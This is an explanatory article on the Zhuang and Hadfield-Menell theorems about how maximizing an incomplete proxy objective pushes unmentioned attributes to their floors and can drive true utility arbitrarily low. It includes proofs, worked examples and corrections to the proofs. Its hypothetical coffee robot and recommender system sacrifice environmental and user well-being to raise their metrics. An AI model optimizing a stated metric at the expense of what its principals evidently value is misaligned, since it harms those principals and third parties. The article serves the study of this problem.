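# When optimizing an incomplete proxy makes true utility arbitrarily low

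## What is an incomplete proxy, and what do the theorems ask about it?

An incomplete proxy is an objective that covers only some of the things its author cares about. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the examples of schools, which care about education but measure test scores, and governments, which care about welfare but measure GDP. He grants that such proxies are useful because the real goal is often too complicated to measure. Incomplete proxies matter in artificial intelligence because designers usually give a system an objective and leave an optimization algorithm to find the behaviour that scores best. Better optimization is good for the designer if the objective is complete, but it may not be if the objective leaves things out. The theorems concern when maximizing some of what a person values leaves that person worse off.

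The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an informal answer in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), written for an Edge.org discussion of Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Russell considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result. He compared this to King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for.

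Russell said his claim "often" holds but did not spell out when. An optimizer that is indifferent to a variable has no reason to change it unless that variable is linked to the ones it is maximizing. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2021) link the variables by having them all draw on the same resources, then prove theorems about what happens. Both were at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and they thank Russell for his advice. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2020, which is the date Neth and others cite. The 2021 date is for the version on the preprint server arXiv.

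One NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) quoted Russell's sentence and was glad to see it formalized. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) favoured the paper for much the same reason, despite doubts about how well the results apply to real systems.

### The model

Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), illustrates the idea with a coffee robot. A person writes a metric that ranks drinks, and the robot buys the beans and the brewing equipment. To have more money for equipment, the robot starts buying beans from black-market growers who damage the environment. The metric doesn't include environmental damage. The coffee gets slightly better, but the person also cares about the environment and is worse off overall.

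The formal model has a *principal*, the person or company whose goals count, and an *agent*, which acts on the principal's behalf. Both terms come from economics, where the usual worry is an employee whose pay rewards the wrong thing. The principal can change the world only through the agent.

An *attribute* is one measurable aspect of the world that the principal values, written as a real number, with higher numbers better. It could be the taste of the coffee or the health of a forest. Neth adds that it could be one person's well-being, or the amount of beauty in the world. A *state* is a list of values, one for each attribute. With L attributes, a state is s = (s₁, s₂, …, s_L), a point in L-dimensional space. (In much of decision theory a "state" is something the decision-maker is unsure about and cannot alter. Here the agent's whole job is to alter it.)

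*True utility*, U, is the principal's own ranking of states. It assigns each state a number that depends on every attribute. Nobody has to be able to write U down, and the problem arises because nobody can. Neth points out that U can be arbitrarily complicated, so it can include fairness if the principal cares about it. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that a fixed list of numbers, reduced to a single number, can represent human preferences on broad tasks. People often have several objectives that they cannot fully rank against each other. This is a fair objection to the model as a description of people, but it weakens the theorems less, because a principal whose preferences fit the model is presumably the easiest kind to serve, and the problem arises even then.

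A *subset proxy* is an objective that depends on only some of the attributes. The principal chooses J of the L attributes (J < L) and gives the agent a function Ũ of those J numbers alone. The rest are *unmentioned attributes*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute the omission to engineering and cognitive limits, while Neth stresses the difficulty of measurement. The term "subset proxy" is Neth's, and it distinguishes this kind of mistake from others. A proxy could instead include every attribute but weight them wrongly, for instance by using x + y when the principal's utility is a different weighted sum of x and y. Or it could track something the principal does not value but which tends to go along with what they do value. Below, "proxy" means a subset proxy unless the text says otherwise.

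The *resource constraint* is a cost function C of the state. A state is feasible only if C(s) is at most zero, so one can read C as the cost of a state minus the available budget. Each attribute also has a *floor*, bᵢ, the lowest value it can take. Putting these together, the feasible set is

S = {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and sᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every attribute i}.

The floors are separate from the cost function. A state can satisfy the cost constraint and still be impossible because one of its attributes is below its floor.

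The world starts in some feasible state, and the agent then moves it continuously through other feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the following about the functions and about the agent:

- U is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. More of anything is better, and utility never jumps.
- C is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. More of anything uses up resources, and less of anything frees them.
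- The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute it mentions.
- The agent eventually maximizes the proxy. Proxy utility approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.
- There is no uncertainty about the state or about the effects of changing it.
- The agent is the only source of change.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that C is strictly increasing. Lowering an unmentioned attribute doesn't reduce the proxy's value, and under this assumption it always frees resources that the agent can use to raise an attribute the proxy does mention. Russell's claim leaves out this step. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the strict-increase assumptions "are doing a lot of work" and that a cursory reader might not notice. In an interview on Imbue's podcast (*Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*), Hadfield-Menell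 said that many of the assumptions resemble the ones economists standardly make about utility functions, and that he would not argue they are necessarily true.

The theorems make the strong assumption that the agent reaches the proxy's maximum, or gets arbitrarily close to it, without interference from anything else in the world. Neth mentions natural disasters and hostile third parties as things the model leaves out. The assumptions about the agent's route are much weaker. The principal treats the agent as a black box, and it may wander, let true utility fall at once, or raise it for a long time first. The model also has no time scale, so the principal can't use it to predict how soon any of this will happen. Results that hold for every route can therefore describe only the eventual outcome.

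Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. That need not be a disaster, since a floor might be quite acceptable, or gains in other attributes might make up for the loss. So they also ask when maximizing the proxy is guaranteed to bring true utility below any given level. Their second theorem gives a condition on U and C for this, and it also requires the floor of an unmentioned attribute to be low enough.

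### A recommender system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that chooses what content to show people online. The designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality (roughly, whether people have meaningful interactions), content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a resource constraint that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers give the system a proxy based on ad revenue and engagement quality.

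The system begins with something like a chronological feed, so diversity and well-being start high. Suppose the starting state is (1, 1, 7, 7), in the order listed above. The squares are 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100, so this state uses the whole budget, and true utility is 16. The proxy is the sum of the first two attributes, and every floor is zero. The table shows one path the system could take, keeping the two mentioned attributes equal to each other and the two unmentioned ones equal to each other.

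| Ad revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility rises to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), the highest value of any feasible state. Up to that point, optimizing the proxy helps the designer, even though the proxy omits two of the four attributes the designer cares about. True utility then falls, passing its starting value of 16 at (7, 7, 1, 1) and ending at 14.14. The system could take a different route, but with these floors it would still end at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), the only feasible state that maximizes the proxy. A proxy that adds up any other two attributes also leads to a true utility of 14.14, because all four attributes enter U and C in the same way.

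True utility rises and then falls because of the squares in the cost function. Cutting diversity from 7 to 6.9 frees 1.39 units of budget, which lets the system raise ad revenue from 1 to about 1.55. That is a good trade if the designer values the two equally. Near the end, cutting diversity from 1 to 0.9 frees only 0.19 units, which raises ad revenue from 7 to about 7.01. The designer loses far more than they gain, but the system still makes the trade because it increases the proxy. On the route in the table, the designer's entire loss relative to the start comes in the last step, where the proxy rises by 0.14 and true utility drops by 1.86.

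In the Imbue interview, Hadfield-Menell described two phases: the optimizer first gathers unused resources, then takes resources from the attributes it has no instructions about. A start at (1, 1, 5, 5) leaves some resources unused, because the squares add up to only 52, while a start at (1, 1, 7, 7) leaves none. From (1, 1, 5, 5), the system can raise ad revenue and engagement quality to 5 each without lowering diversity or well-being, and true utility rises from 12 to 20. After that it has to take from diversity and well-being, and true utility drops to 14.14, as before. The designer ends up 5.86 below the peak but still 2.14 above the start. Whether the proxy did harm therefore depends on the point of comparison, and a designer who starts from a bad enough position may be happy with the outcome.

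The attributes' lower bounds also matter. If diversity and well-being could not go below 1, the system would stop at (7, 7, 1, 1), and a designer who started at (1, 1, 7, 7) would end with the same utility they started with.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that this example meets the conditions of their second theorem. If it did, low enough floors would let true utility fall below any level. Suppose the floors for diversity and well-being are −1,000 instead of zero, and the system starts at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) and lowers diversity to −1. The square of −1 is 1, so the move uses a unit of budget instead of freeing some. That leaves 99 units for ad revenue and engagement quality, which can now reach only about 7.04 each, so the proxy falls from 14.14 to 14.07. Because going below zero lowers the proxy, the system stays at zero however low the floors are. True utility ends at 14.14, the same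 as with floors at zero.

A sum of squares increases with an attribute only while that attribute is positive. Below zero, the sum decreases as the attribute increases, so the assumption that C is strictly increasing fails. The example correctly illustrates a proxy that helps at first and then does harm, but the harm is limited. True utility can fall without limit only if reducing an attribute the proxy omits keeps freeing resources, however low that attribute already is.

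## Why does maximizing the proxy push unmentioned attributes to their floors?

Neth gives the example of a university department that measures its success by the number of papers its members publish. The department also cares whether the papers are original and significant, but the count omits both, and both take time. A researcher who puts less effort into originality can spend the time saved on another variation of the same paper. This raises the count, and the researcher can repeat the trade until there is no originality left to cut.

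The first theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is a general version of this. If a proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it mentions, and the agent's sequence of states converges to a state s\*, then every unmentioned attribute k is at its floor in s\* (s\*ₖ = bₖ). Converging to s\* means that, for any distance, however small, the states eventually stay within that distance of s\*. The theorem holds however the proxy weighs the attributes it mentions.

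### The proof

The proof is an exchange argument. If the agent ended at s\* with some unmentioned attribute k still above its floor, a swap could raise the proxy further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the proof in a few sentences, and Neth writes it out in full.

1. The state s\* is feasible, so C(s\*) ≤ 0. Every state along the way was feasible, and because C is continuous, feasible states cannot converge to an infeasible one.
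2. Lower attribute k by an amount ε, small enough that k doesn't drop below its floor. There is room to do this because k started above the floor.
3. The cost is now strictly below zero, because C is strictly increasing in k. Lowering k has freed some resources.
4. The proxy has not changed, because it does not depend on k.
5. Raise a mentioned attribute j by an amount δ. Because C is continuous, a small enough increase costs no more than step 3 freed, and the new state is feasible.
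6. The proxy is now higher than it was at s\*, because it is strictly increasing in j.
7. But the agent maximizes the proxy in the long run, and the proxy is continuous, so no feasible state can have a higher proxy value than s\*. This contradicts step 6, so k must have been at its floor after all.

The sizes of ε and δ don't matter. The agent will give up a large amount of k for a tiny amount of j, because k contributes nothing to the proxy. Economists call this kind of outcome a corner solution. For example, a shopper who gets nothing out of a good buys none of it, whatever the price. One NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper restated the theorem without symbols: if going further in one direction always lets the agent gain more in the others, an optimal agent goes as far in that direction as it can.

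Step 3 is the one that failed in the recommender example, where lowering diversity below zero used up budget. The assumption about C is stronger than this argument needs, because the cost must increase strictly in the unmentioned attributes but only has to be continuous in the mentioned ones.

Steps 2 and 5 also assume that the agent can lower k and raise j without changing any other attribute, which isn't true of attributes that can only change together. Step 4 doesn't apply if the proxy includes every attribute but weights them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies that kind of proxy separately.

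### A two-attribute example

Neth gives an example with two attributes, x for happiness and y for beauty, where true utility is x + y. Both attributes have a floor of zero, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Each extra unit of an attribute doubles how much of the 20 it uses.

The best feasible state splits the budget evenly. Then 2ˣ and 2ʸ are both 10, so x and y are both about 3.32, and true utility is 6.64. Now suppose beauty is hard to measure, and the principal gives the agent the proxy x. By Theorem 1, y ends at 0, which still uses 2⁰ = 1 unit of budget and leaves 19 for x. The agent ends at about (4.25, 0), with a true utility of 4.25.

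The table shows how much x the agent can afford at different levels of y.

| y | Budget left for x | Highest x | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 10 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 12 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 18 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 19 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Once the agent has spent the whole budget, it can raise x only by lowering y. For a very small cut in y, the gain in x is 2ʸ⁻ˣ times the size of the cut. At (3.32, 3.32) this rate is 1, an even swap. At (4, 2) it is 1/4, and at (4.25, 0) it is 1/19. A principal who values x and y equally should refuse any swap at a rate below 1, but the agent accepts them all. The rate gets smaller but never reaches zero, so the agent keeps lowering y until y reaches its floor.

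### What the theorem leaves open

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their result is unsurprising and that the end state "may not even be suboptimal". Sometimes the principal would want an unmentioned attribute to be at its floor. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. With floors at zero, the agent ends at (0, 5), with a true utility of 10. The principal could not do better, because each unit allocated to y adds 2 to true utility, while each unit allocated to x adds only 1. Neth points out that the agent's end state is optimal wherever the floors are.

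In other cases, whether the agent lowers x too far depends on the floor. Neth also considers the constraint 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, where true utility is again x + 2y and the proxy again omits x. At any given level, x uses eight times as much of the limit of 20 as y would. With floors at zero, the agent ends at (0, 3.58), which is also the best feasible state, with a true utility of 7.17. If the floor for x were −1, the agent would continue to (−1, 4), where true utility is 7. It would slightly overshoot the best feasible state, which would then be about (−0.26, 3.74), with a true utility of 7.21.

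As with the recommender system, whether the principal ends up worse off also depends on the starting state. In the two-attribute example, a principal who starts at (3, 3) has a true utility of 6 and ends with 4.25. The agent could take many routes between the two. It might first use up the spare budget and raise true utility to its peak of 6.64, then lower it. Or it might immediately cut y to zero, which drops true utility to 3, and then raise x to 4.25. A principal who began watching after the cut would see the proxy and true utility rise together until the end.

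Because the model has no time scale, the theorem describes only the long run. Neth thinks it would still be foolish to count on the proxy not failing within our lifetimes.

There is also the condition that the states converge. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that they may not. Neth avoids the problem by treating the feasible set, floors included, as closed and bounded, which guarantees that the proxy has a maximum. But this doesn't follow from a strictly increasing cost function. Suppose the cost is C = y − 1 − e⁻ˣ, with both floors at zero and x as the proxy. Raising x always uses some budget, but even an unlimited amount of x uses less than one unit in total. The agent can therefore hold y at 1 and raise x forever. The proxy grows without limit while y never goes near its floor. The exchange argument has no grip here, because there is no final state to improve on. (If true utility is x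 + y, the principal has no reason to complain either.)

If the feasible set is bounded, the conclusion holds even if the agent never settles on one state. For example, with a third attribute z, the constraint x + y + z ≤ 5, floors at zero, and the proxy x + y, many states tie for the highest proxy value of 5. The agent could alternate between (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0) forever, but all the tied states have z = 0 because the exchange argument applies to each of them. As the proxy approaches its maximum, z must approach its floor, even if x and y keep changing.

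The model has no uncertainty, but its result can be extended to some cases with uncertainty. Neth suggests reading each attribute as an expected value. The same proof then shows that the *expected* amount of beauty ends at its floor. This works only if the principal cares about each attribute's expected value separately, which excludes, for example, a principal who cares whether happiness and beauty tend to occur together.

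### Proxies that are only correlated with the goal

None of the seven steps uses true utility. Neth observes that the proof requires the proxy, but not true utility, to increase in the attributes the proxy mentions. The theorem therefore also covers *correlated proxies*, where the principal cares about those attributes only as a sign of something else.

Suppose the constraint is still 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and the floors are still zero, but the principal now values only x. They can't measure x, so they give the agent the proxy y, because x and y rose together perfectly in the states they have seen, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The agent ends at (0, 4.25), where true utility is 0, the lowest value that any feasible state allows. In the original example, the principal valued the attribute that the agent was maximizing, and ended with a true utility of 4.25.

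The principal's observations were accurate. In the three states, x and y rose together because the budget in use rose from 4 to 8 to 16 units. Once the agent has used all 20 units, it can get more y only by giving up x, so the correlation turns negative. Neth proposes that correlations disappear under optimization because the agent minimizes unmentioned attributes. He only sketches this explanation, since a full account would need a probability distribution over states to define the correlation.

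Correlations can also disappear for reasons unrelated to shared resources. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists four ways in which optimizing a measure can destroy its relationship to the goal. In the regressional kind, the measure is the goal plus random error. Picking the highest scores also picks large errors, so the goal comes out lower than the scores. This can happen without any attribute going to its floor. The example above is closer to the extremal kind, in which optimization moves the world into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In the example, that region begins where the spare budget runs out.

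*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) supplies the definition that Neth leaves out. An objective is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true objective across the situations and actions that arise under some *base policy*, meaning an existing way of behaving. In one test, a few simulated self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true objective is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the self-driving cars follow a standard model of human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when Laidlaw and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down and the cars did worse on the true objective than under the base policy. The same thing happened in simulations of pandemic control and blood sugar regulation, and in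 training a language model on a learned estimate of human preferences. These results confirm that such correlations are fragile, but they don't show whether competition for resources caused the breakdowns.

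## When can true utility fall below any level?

In the two-attribute example, beauty (y) has a floor of zero, and an agent that maximizes happiness (x) ends with a true utility of 4.25. If beauty could go lower, the agent would keep cutting it. With a floor of −3, the agent would end at about (4.31, −3), where true utility is 1.31. True utility would be −5.68 with a floor of −10 and −95.68 with a floor of −100. Happiness can never reach 4.33, even if beauty uses none of the budget, so each further cut to beauty lowers true utility by almost the full amount of the cut.

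A lower floor doesn't always hurt the principal. In Neth's linear example, the proxy is the attribute the principal values more, so a lower floor for the other attribute only lets the agent move more resources to the better use. The second theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is about which combinations of utility and cost functions make every subset proxy behave like the first example.

### The statement of Theorem 2

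Maximizing a proxy is *u-costly*, for a chosen number u, if it guarantees that true utility ends up at u or lower. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's formal definition sets a requirement for each of two kinds of agent. If the agent's proxy value approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows, true utility must approach a limit of at most u. If the proxy value only keeps returning close to that maximum, true utility must keep returning to u or lower. True utility might not approach a limit, so Neth refines the first requirement to say that, in the long run, true utility must not keep rising above u by any fixed amount.

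The *compactness condition* is that, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. A set of lists of real numbers is compact if it is closed (it contains its boundary) and bounded (it fits inside some box). Because U and C are continuous, the set in the condition is always closed, so the condition only requires it to be bounded. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's loose explanation, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable.

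The two-attribute example meets the condition. If 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, neither attribute can reach 4.33. If x + y must also be at least 0, neither attribute can be below −4.33, so all states that satisfy both limits fit inside a square. The same reasoning works for any other utility level, with a square of a different size.

The condition leaves out the floors. If it included them, the set would be bounded in nearly every example, harmful or harmless, and the condition would not distinguish between the two.

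Theorem 2 fixes U and C and lets the floors vary. The compactness condition holds if and only if:

- for every utility level u,
- for every subset proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it mentions,
- and for every attribute k that the proxy omits,
- there is a number B such that, if the floor of k is below B, maximizing the proxy is u-costly.

The floor depends on the utility level, which is chosen first. For any level, whether −1,000 or −1,000,000, some floor is low enough for true utility to fall below it, though a worse level may need a lower floor. If the floors are fixed, true utility can't fall without limit, because it can't be lower than it would be with every attribute at its floor.

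Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a low enough floor for any one omitted attribute lets true utility fall below a given level. Neth restates the theorem for "some" omitted attribute instead of every one, which makes the guarantee weaker.

The role of the floors is easy to miss. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), an earlier version of the proofs, calls compactness "the key criterion". The published paper lists two criteria, compactness and a low enough floor for at least one unmentioned attribute. Hadfield-Menell's thesis, a year later, again names only compactness, although the theorem still includes the floor.

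### Why a low enough floor is ruinous

The risk argument depends on the "if compact, then costly" direction, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove by reusing the exchange argument from Theorem 1.

1. Choose a utility level u, a proxy and an omitted attribute k, and hold the floors of all the other attributes fixed.
2. Let G be the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint, have true utility of at least u, and respect every floor except that of k. By the compactness condition, G is compact.
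3. If G is empty, every feasible state has a true utility below u, and the proof is finished.
4. Otherwise, the proxy has a highest value on G, because a continuous function on a non-empty compact set always has a maximum. Call a state where it reaches that maximum g.
5. Starting from g, lower k a little and spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute. The proxy is now higher than at g. The new state is feasible as long as the floor of k is below its value in g, so that value can serve as B.
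6. The highest proxy value that the agent can reach is therefore above the proxy's value at g. An agent that approaches it must eventually go above g's value and stay there.
7. Every feasible state with a true utility of at least u belongs to G, where the proxy never exceeds its value at g. Once the agent has passed that value, true utility must be below u.

The set G excludes the floor of k because otherwise g might change whenever the floor did, and there might be no fixed value to use as B.

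In the two-attribute example with u = 0, g is the feasible state with the most happiness where x + y is at least 0. This is about (4.318, −4.318), so B is −4.318. Suppose the floor for beauty is −5. The agent lowers beauty by 0.68 units to reach the floor and gains less than 0.002 units of happiness, so true utility falls from 0 to −0.68.

A shorter proof uses the conclusion of Theorem 1. Consider the set of states that the resource constraint allows and whose true utility is at least u. This set is compact, so attribute k has a lowest value in it, m. By Theorem 1, the agent pushes k to its floor. If the floor is below m, the final state is not in this set, so its true utility is below u. Since m depends only on u and k, the same m works for every proxy that omits k, wherever the other floors are.

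The shorter proof requires the feasible set to be bounded so that Theorem 1's conclusion holds even for an agent that never settles on one state. The compactness condition guarantees that the set is bounded. Every feasible state has at least as much utility as the state with every attribute at its floor, so the whole feasible set lies inside one of the sets that the condition makes compact. This rules out cases like the earlier one, in which the agent could raise x forever without needing to lower y.

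Compactness is not enough if C is not strictly increasing, as in the recommender example. The feasible states there form a ball of radius 10, which is bounded, so the compactness condition holds. But step 5 fails once an attribute is at zero, because reducing it further frees no resources.

The theorem gives no indication of how low a floor has to be. Suppose true utility is U = −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ and x + y is at most 10. More of each attribute is always better, but the benefit shrinks as the attribute grows, and shortages quickly become severe. The best feasible state is (5, 5), with a true utility of about −0.01. If the agent maximizes x, the outcome depends on the floor for y:

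| Floor for y | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0) | −1.00 |
| −3 | (13, −3) | −20.1 |
| −10 | (20, −10) | −22,026 |

At (10, 0), moving one more unit from y to x raises the principal's utility by about 0.00003 through x and lowers it by about 1.72 through y, but the agent still makes the move. A floor just below −6.9 lets true utility fall under −1,000. In the two-attribute example, where utility is a plain sum, the floor would have to be below −1,004 for the same to happen.

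### Linear utility with a linear constraint

The compactness condition never holds if both U and C are linear. Each attribute then yields a fixed amount of true utility per unit of resources in every state. For any two attributes, shifting resources from the one that yields less to the one that yields more, or in either direction if they yield the same, leaves the cost unchanged and doesn't lower true utility. This shift can continue forever, so the set of feasible states with at least the original utility is unbounded.

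Neth illustrates this with U = x + 2y and the constraint x + y ≤ 5. Along the line x + 2y = 4, one can increase y and lower x indefinitely while staying in the set of feasible states with a utility of at least 1. The table shows the effect of lowering the omitted attribute's floor for this utility function and for U = x + y.

| Floor of omitted attribute | U = x + 2y, proxy y | U = x + 2y, proxy x | U = x + y, either proxy |
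|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| −10 | 20 | −5 | 5 |
| −100 | 110 | −95 | 5 |

With U = x + 2y, lowering the floor by one unit raises utility if the principal gives the agent the proxy y, but reduces it by one unit if the proxy is x. With U = x + y, neither proxy does harm once the agent has used the whole budget, because swapping x for y leaves utility unchanged.

A failure of the compactness condition is no evidence that a particular proxy is safe, since the condition fails in all three columns and the middle one is ruinous. It fails because a proxy that mentions only the attribute where resources do the most good is safe. The same rule gives a safe proxy when there are more than two linear attributes. A principal who knew which attribute this was could safely omit the others.

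For every proxy to fail, either U or C has to be curved. The best attribute to put the next unit of resources into can then change as the agent moves, and if the curve is steep enough, putting more into any one attribute eventually becomes a mistake. C is curved in the two-attribute example, and U is curved in the example with exponentials.

### Sensitivity

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two kinds of curvature in one quantity. The *sensitivity* of an attribute is the true utility gained per unit of resources spent on it in the current state:

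sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ).

The numerator is the utility gained per unit of a small increase in the attribute, and the denominator is the resources used per unit of that increase. Sensitivity falls as an attribute grows if further increases add less utility, use more resources, or both. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe sensitivity as how much the person cares about the attribute in the current state, and later use it to guide the choice of proxies.

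In the two-attribute example, x and y both have a sensitivity of 0.144 at the best state, (3.32, 3.32). At the agent's final state, (4.25, 0), the sensitivity of x has fallen to 0.076 and that of y has risen to 1.44. Their ratio, 1/19, is the swap rate from the earlier table.

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a set of conditions that guarantee it. Their Proposition 1 has three:

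- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute increases, and it falls to zero in the limit.
- U and C are both *additively separable*, meaning that each is a sum of separate functions of the individual attributes. How much one attribute matters, or costs, then never depends on the level of another.
- The marginal cost of every attribute (∂C/∂sᵢ) always stays above some fixed positive number.

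The example with exponentials meets all three conditions. The sensitivity of x is e⁻ˣ, which falls to zero as x grows, and each unit of either attribute uses one unit of budget.

Diminishing returns alone don't let true utility fall below any level, because sensitivity also has to get low enough. Suppose the sensitivity of y falls from 4 towards 3 as y rises, and that of x falls from 2 towards 1 as x rises. Both attributes have diminishing returns, but moving resources from x to y always helps the principal, so the proxy y is safe.

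The condition on marginal cost ensures that cutting an attribute keeps freeing a useful amount of resources. The two-attribute example violates this condition, because the cost of a unit of beauty shrinks towards zero as beauty falls. The example is still compact, so the conditions in Proposition 1 are sufficient for compactness but not necessary. But the marginal cost condition can't be dropped. If U = ln(1 + eˣ) + ln(1 + eʸ) and eˣ + eʸ is at most 20, the other two conditions hold and compactness fails. An agent that maximizes x lowers true utility from its peak of 4.80 towards 3.04. True utility never falls below 3.04, however low the floor for y is.

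Separability isn't necessary either. If true utility in the two-attribute example were (x + y)³, it would no longer be separable, but it would rank the states in the same order and still meet the compactness condition.

In the Alignment Newsletter, a contributor named Flo wrote that using the AI system is worse than not using it when the conditions of Proposition 1 hold and the floors are low enough. This is a good summary except that it requires diminishing returns in utility, while Proposition 1 also allows linear utility with rising costs. Hadfield-Menell writes in the thesis that overoptimization eventually happens if utility has diminishing returns and the attributes share resources. He calls these conditions "fairly general" and thinks this fits how common the problem is in practice. But he leaves out the low floors, and without them the loss may be small or may not occur.

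### A gap in the proof of Proposition 1

To prove Proposition 1, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a feasible state and show that a straight line in any direction eventually reaches states that are either infeasible or have utility below u. This doesn't quite prove that the set of feasible states with utility at least u is bounded, because the set could extend forever along a curve. The parabola y = x², for example, is unbounded, but any straight line from the origin meets it at most once more.

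The proposition is still true. To prove it, we can measure each attribute by the amount of resources it uses instead of in its own units. Separability makes this possible, because the resources an attribute uses then depend only on its own value. In the new units, the constraint is a limit on the sum of the attributes, and the slope of utility in each attribute equals that attribute's sensitivity.

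To reach a feasible state very far from the start, the agent can put many more resources into some attributes only by taking many from others. Let T be the largest amount of resources taken from any one attribute, and let a be the sensitivity of that attribute at the start. Sensitivity doesn't fall as an attribute is lowered, so this cut lowers the principal's utility by at least a × T. The resources available for other attributes are at most T for each attribute that loses some, plus whatever was unused at the start. They go to attributes whose sensitivity is falling to zero, so the utility they add grows more and more slowly compared with T. Once T is large enough, the loss exceeds the gain by any chosen margin. All feasible states with a utility of at least u therefore lie within some fixed distance of the start. The condition on marginal cost allows the conversion back to the original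 units, since it ensures that a large change in an attribute is also a large change in resources.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper wondered whether its results were "just nonlinear warps" of simpler ones with linear utility, but guessed that this wasn't quite true. The guess was right for Proposition 1. The change of units makes the constraint linear, but utility must remain nonlinear because the compactness condition fails when both are linear.

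### The converse

Theorem 2 also has an "only if" direction. If the compactness condition fails, then for some utility level and some proxy, low floors don't guarantee a bad outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell try to prove this by constructing such a proxy. If the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is unbounded, it contains an infinite sequence of states along which some attribute goes to plus or minus infinity. They look for a proxy that keeps increasing along this sequence and a route that takes the agent through every state in it. True utility would then keep returning to at least u.

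If the attribute goes to plus infinity, the proof uses it as the proxy. To get from one state in the sequence to the next, the agent first lowers the attributes that are lower in the next state, then raises those that are higher. Every point on this route is feasible, because it has no more of any attribute than one of the two states does. But the route may take an attribute below its floor. In the example with U = x + 2y, x goes to minus infinity as y goes to plus infinity, so the route eventually takes x below any floor.

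If the attribute goes to minus infinity, the proxy mentions all the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assign it a value at each state in the sequence, equal to minus the value of the falling attribute. They then fill in the rest of the function with the Tietze extension theorem, a standard result by which one can extend a continuous function on a closed set to the whole space. This has three problems:

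- The Tietze theorem guarantees that the extended function is continuous, but not that it is increasing. Theorem 2 is only about proxies that are strictly increasing.
- The route takes the falling attribute below its own floor, wherever that floor is.
- Sometimes no continuous function has the assigned values. In the example with logarithms, x approaches ln 20, or about 3.00, as y falls. The proxy would have to go to infinity as x approaches an ordinary finite number.

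Hadfield-Menell's thesis uses the same construction. The four NeurIPS reviewers of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper reported no error in it, though one said they had only skimmed the long proofs and another had not checked the proofs in detail.

A simpler construction avoids the Tietze theorem altogether. Pick one state from the sequence, and set the floor of every attribute at its value in that state. Choose any attribute other than the falling one as the proxy. By the exchange argument, the agent leaves everything else at its floor and raises the chosen attribute at least as high as it was in the state we picked. True utility is therefore at least u. Later states in the sequence give floors for the falling attribute that are as low as one likes, so there is no B below which a bad outcome is certain. (If no attribute in the sequence goes to minus infinity, one can set fixed floors below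 all of its states, and the original zigzag works.)

This repair moves all the floors at once. In their proof of the forward direction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell hold the other floors fixed, which lets B depend on them. If the whole theorem is read that way, the converse holds for two attributes but is false for three or more. A counterexample has true utility 2x + 2y + z and the constraint

x + y + 3 × max(x, y) + z ≤ 0.

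Suppose the proxy is z. If the floors for x and y are −100 and 0, the agent ends at (−100, 0, 100), where true utility is −100. Lowering only the floor for x reduces true utility without limit, and the same is true of any other single floor when the proxy omits that attribute. But if the floors for x and y are both −100, the agent ends at (−100, −100, 500), where true utility is +100. Lowering both floors together keeps raising true utility, so the compactness condition fails even though lowering any one floor alone can reduce true utility without limit.

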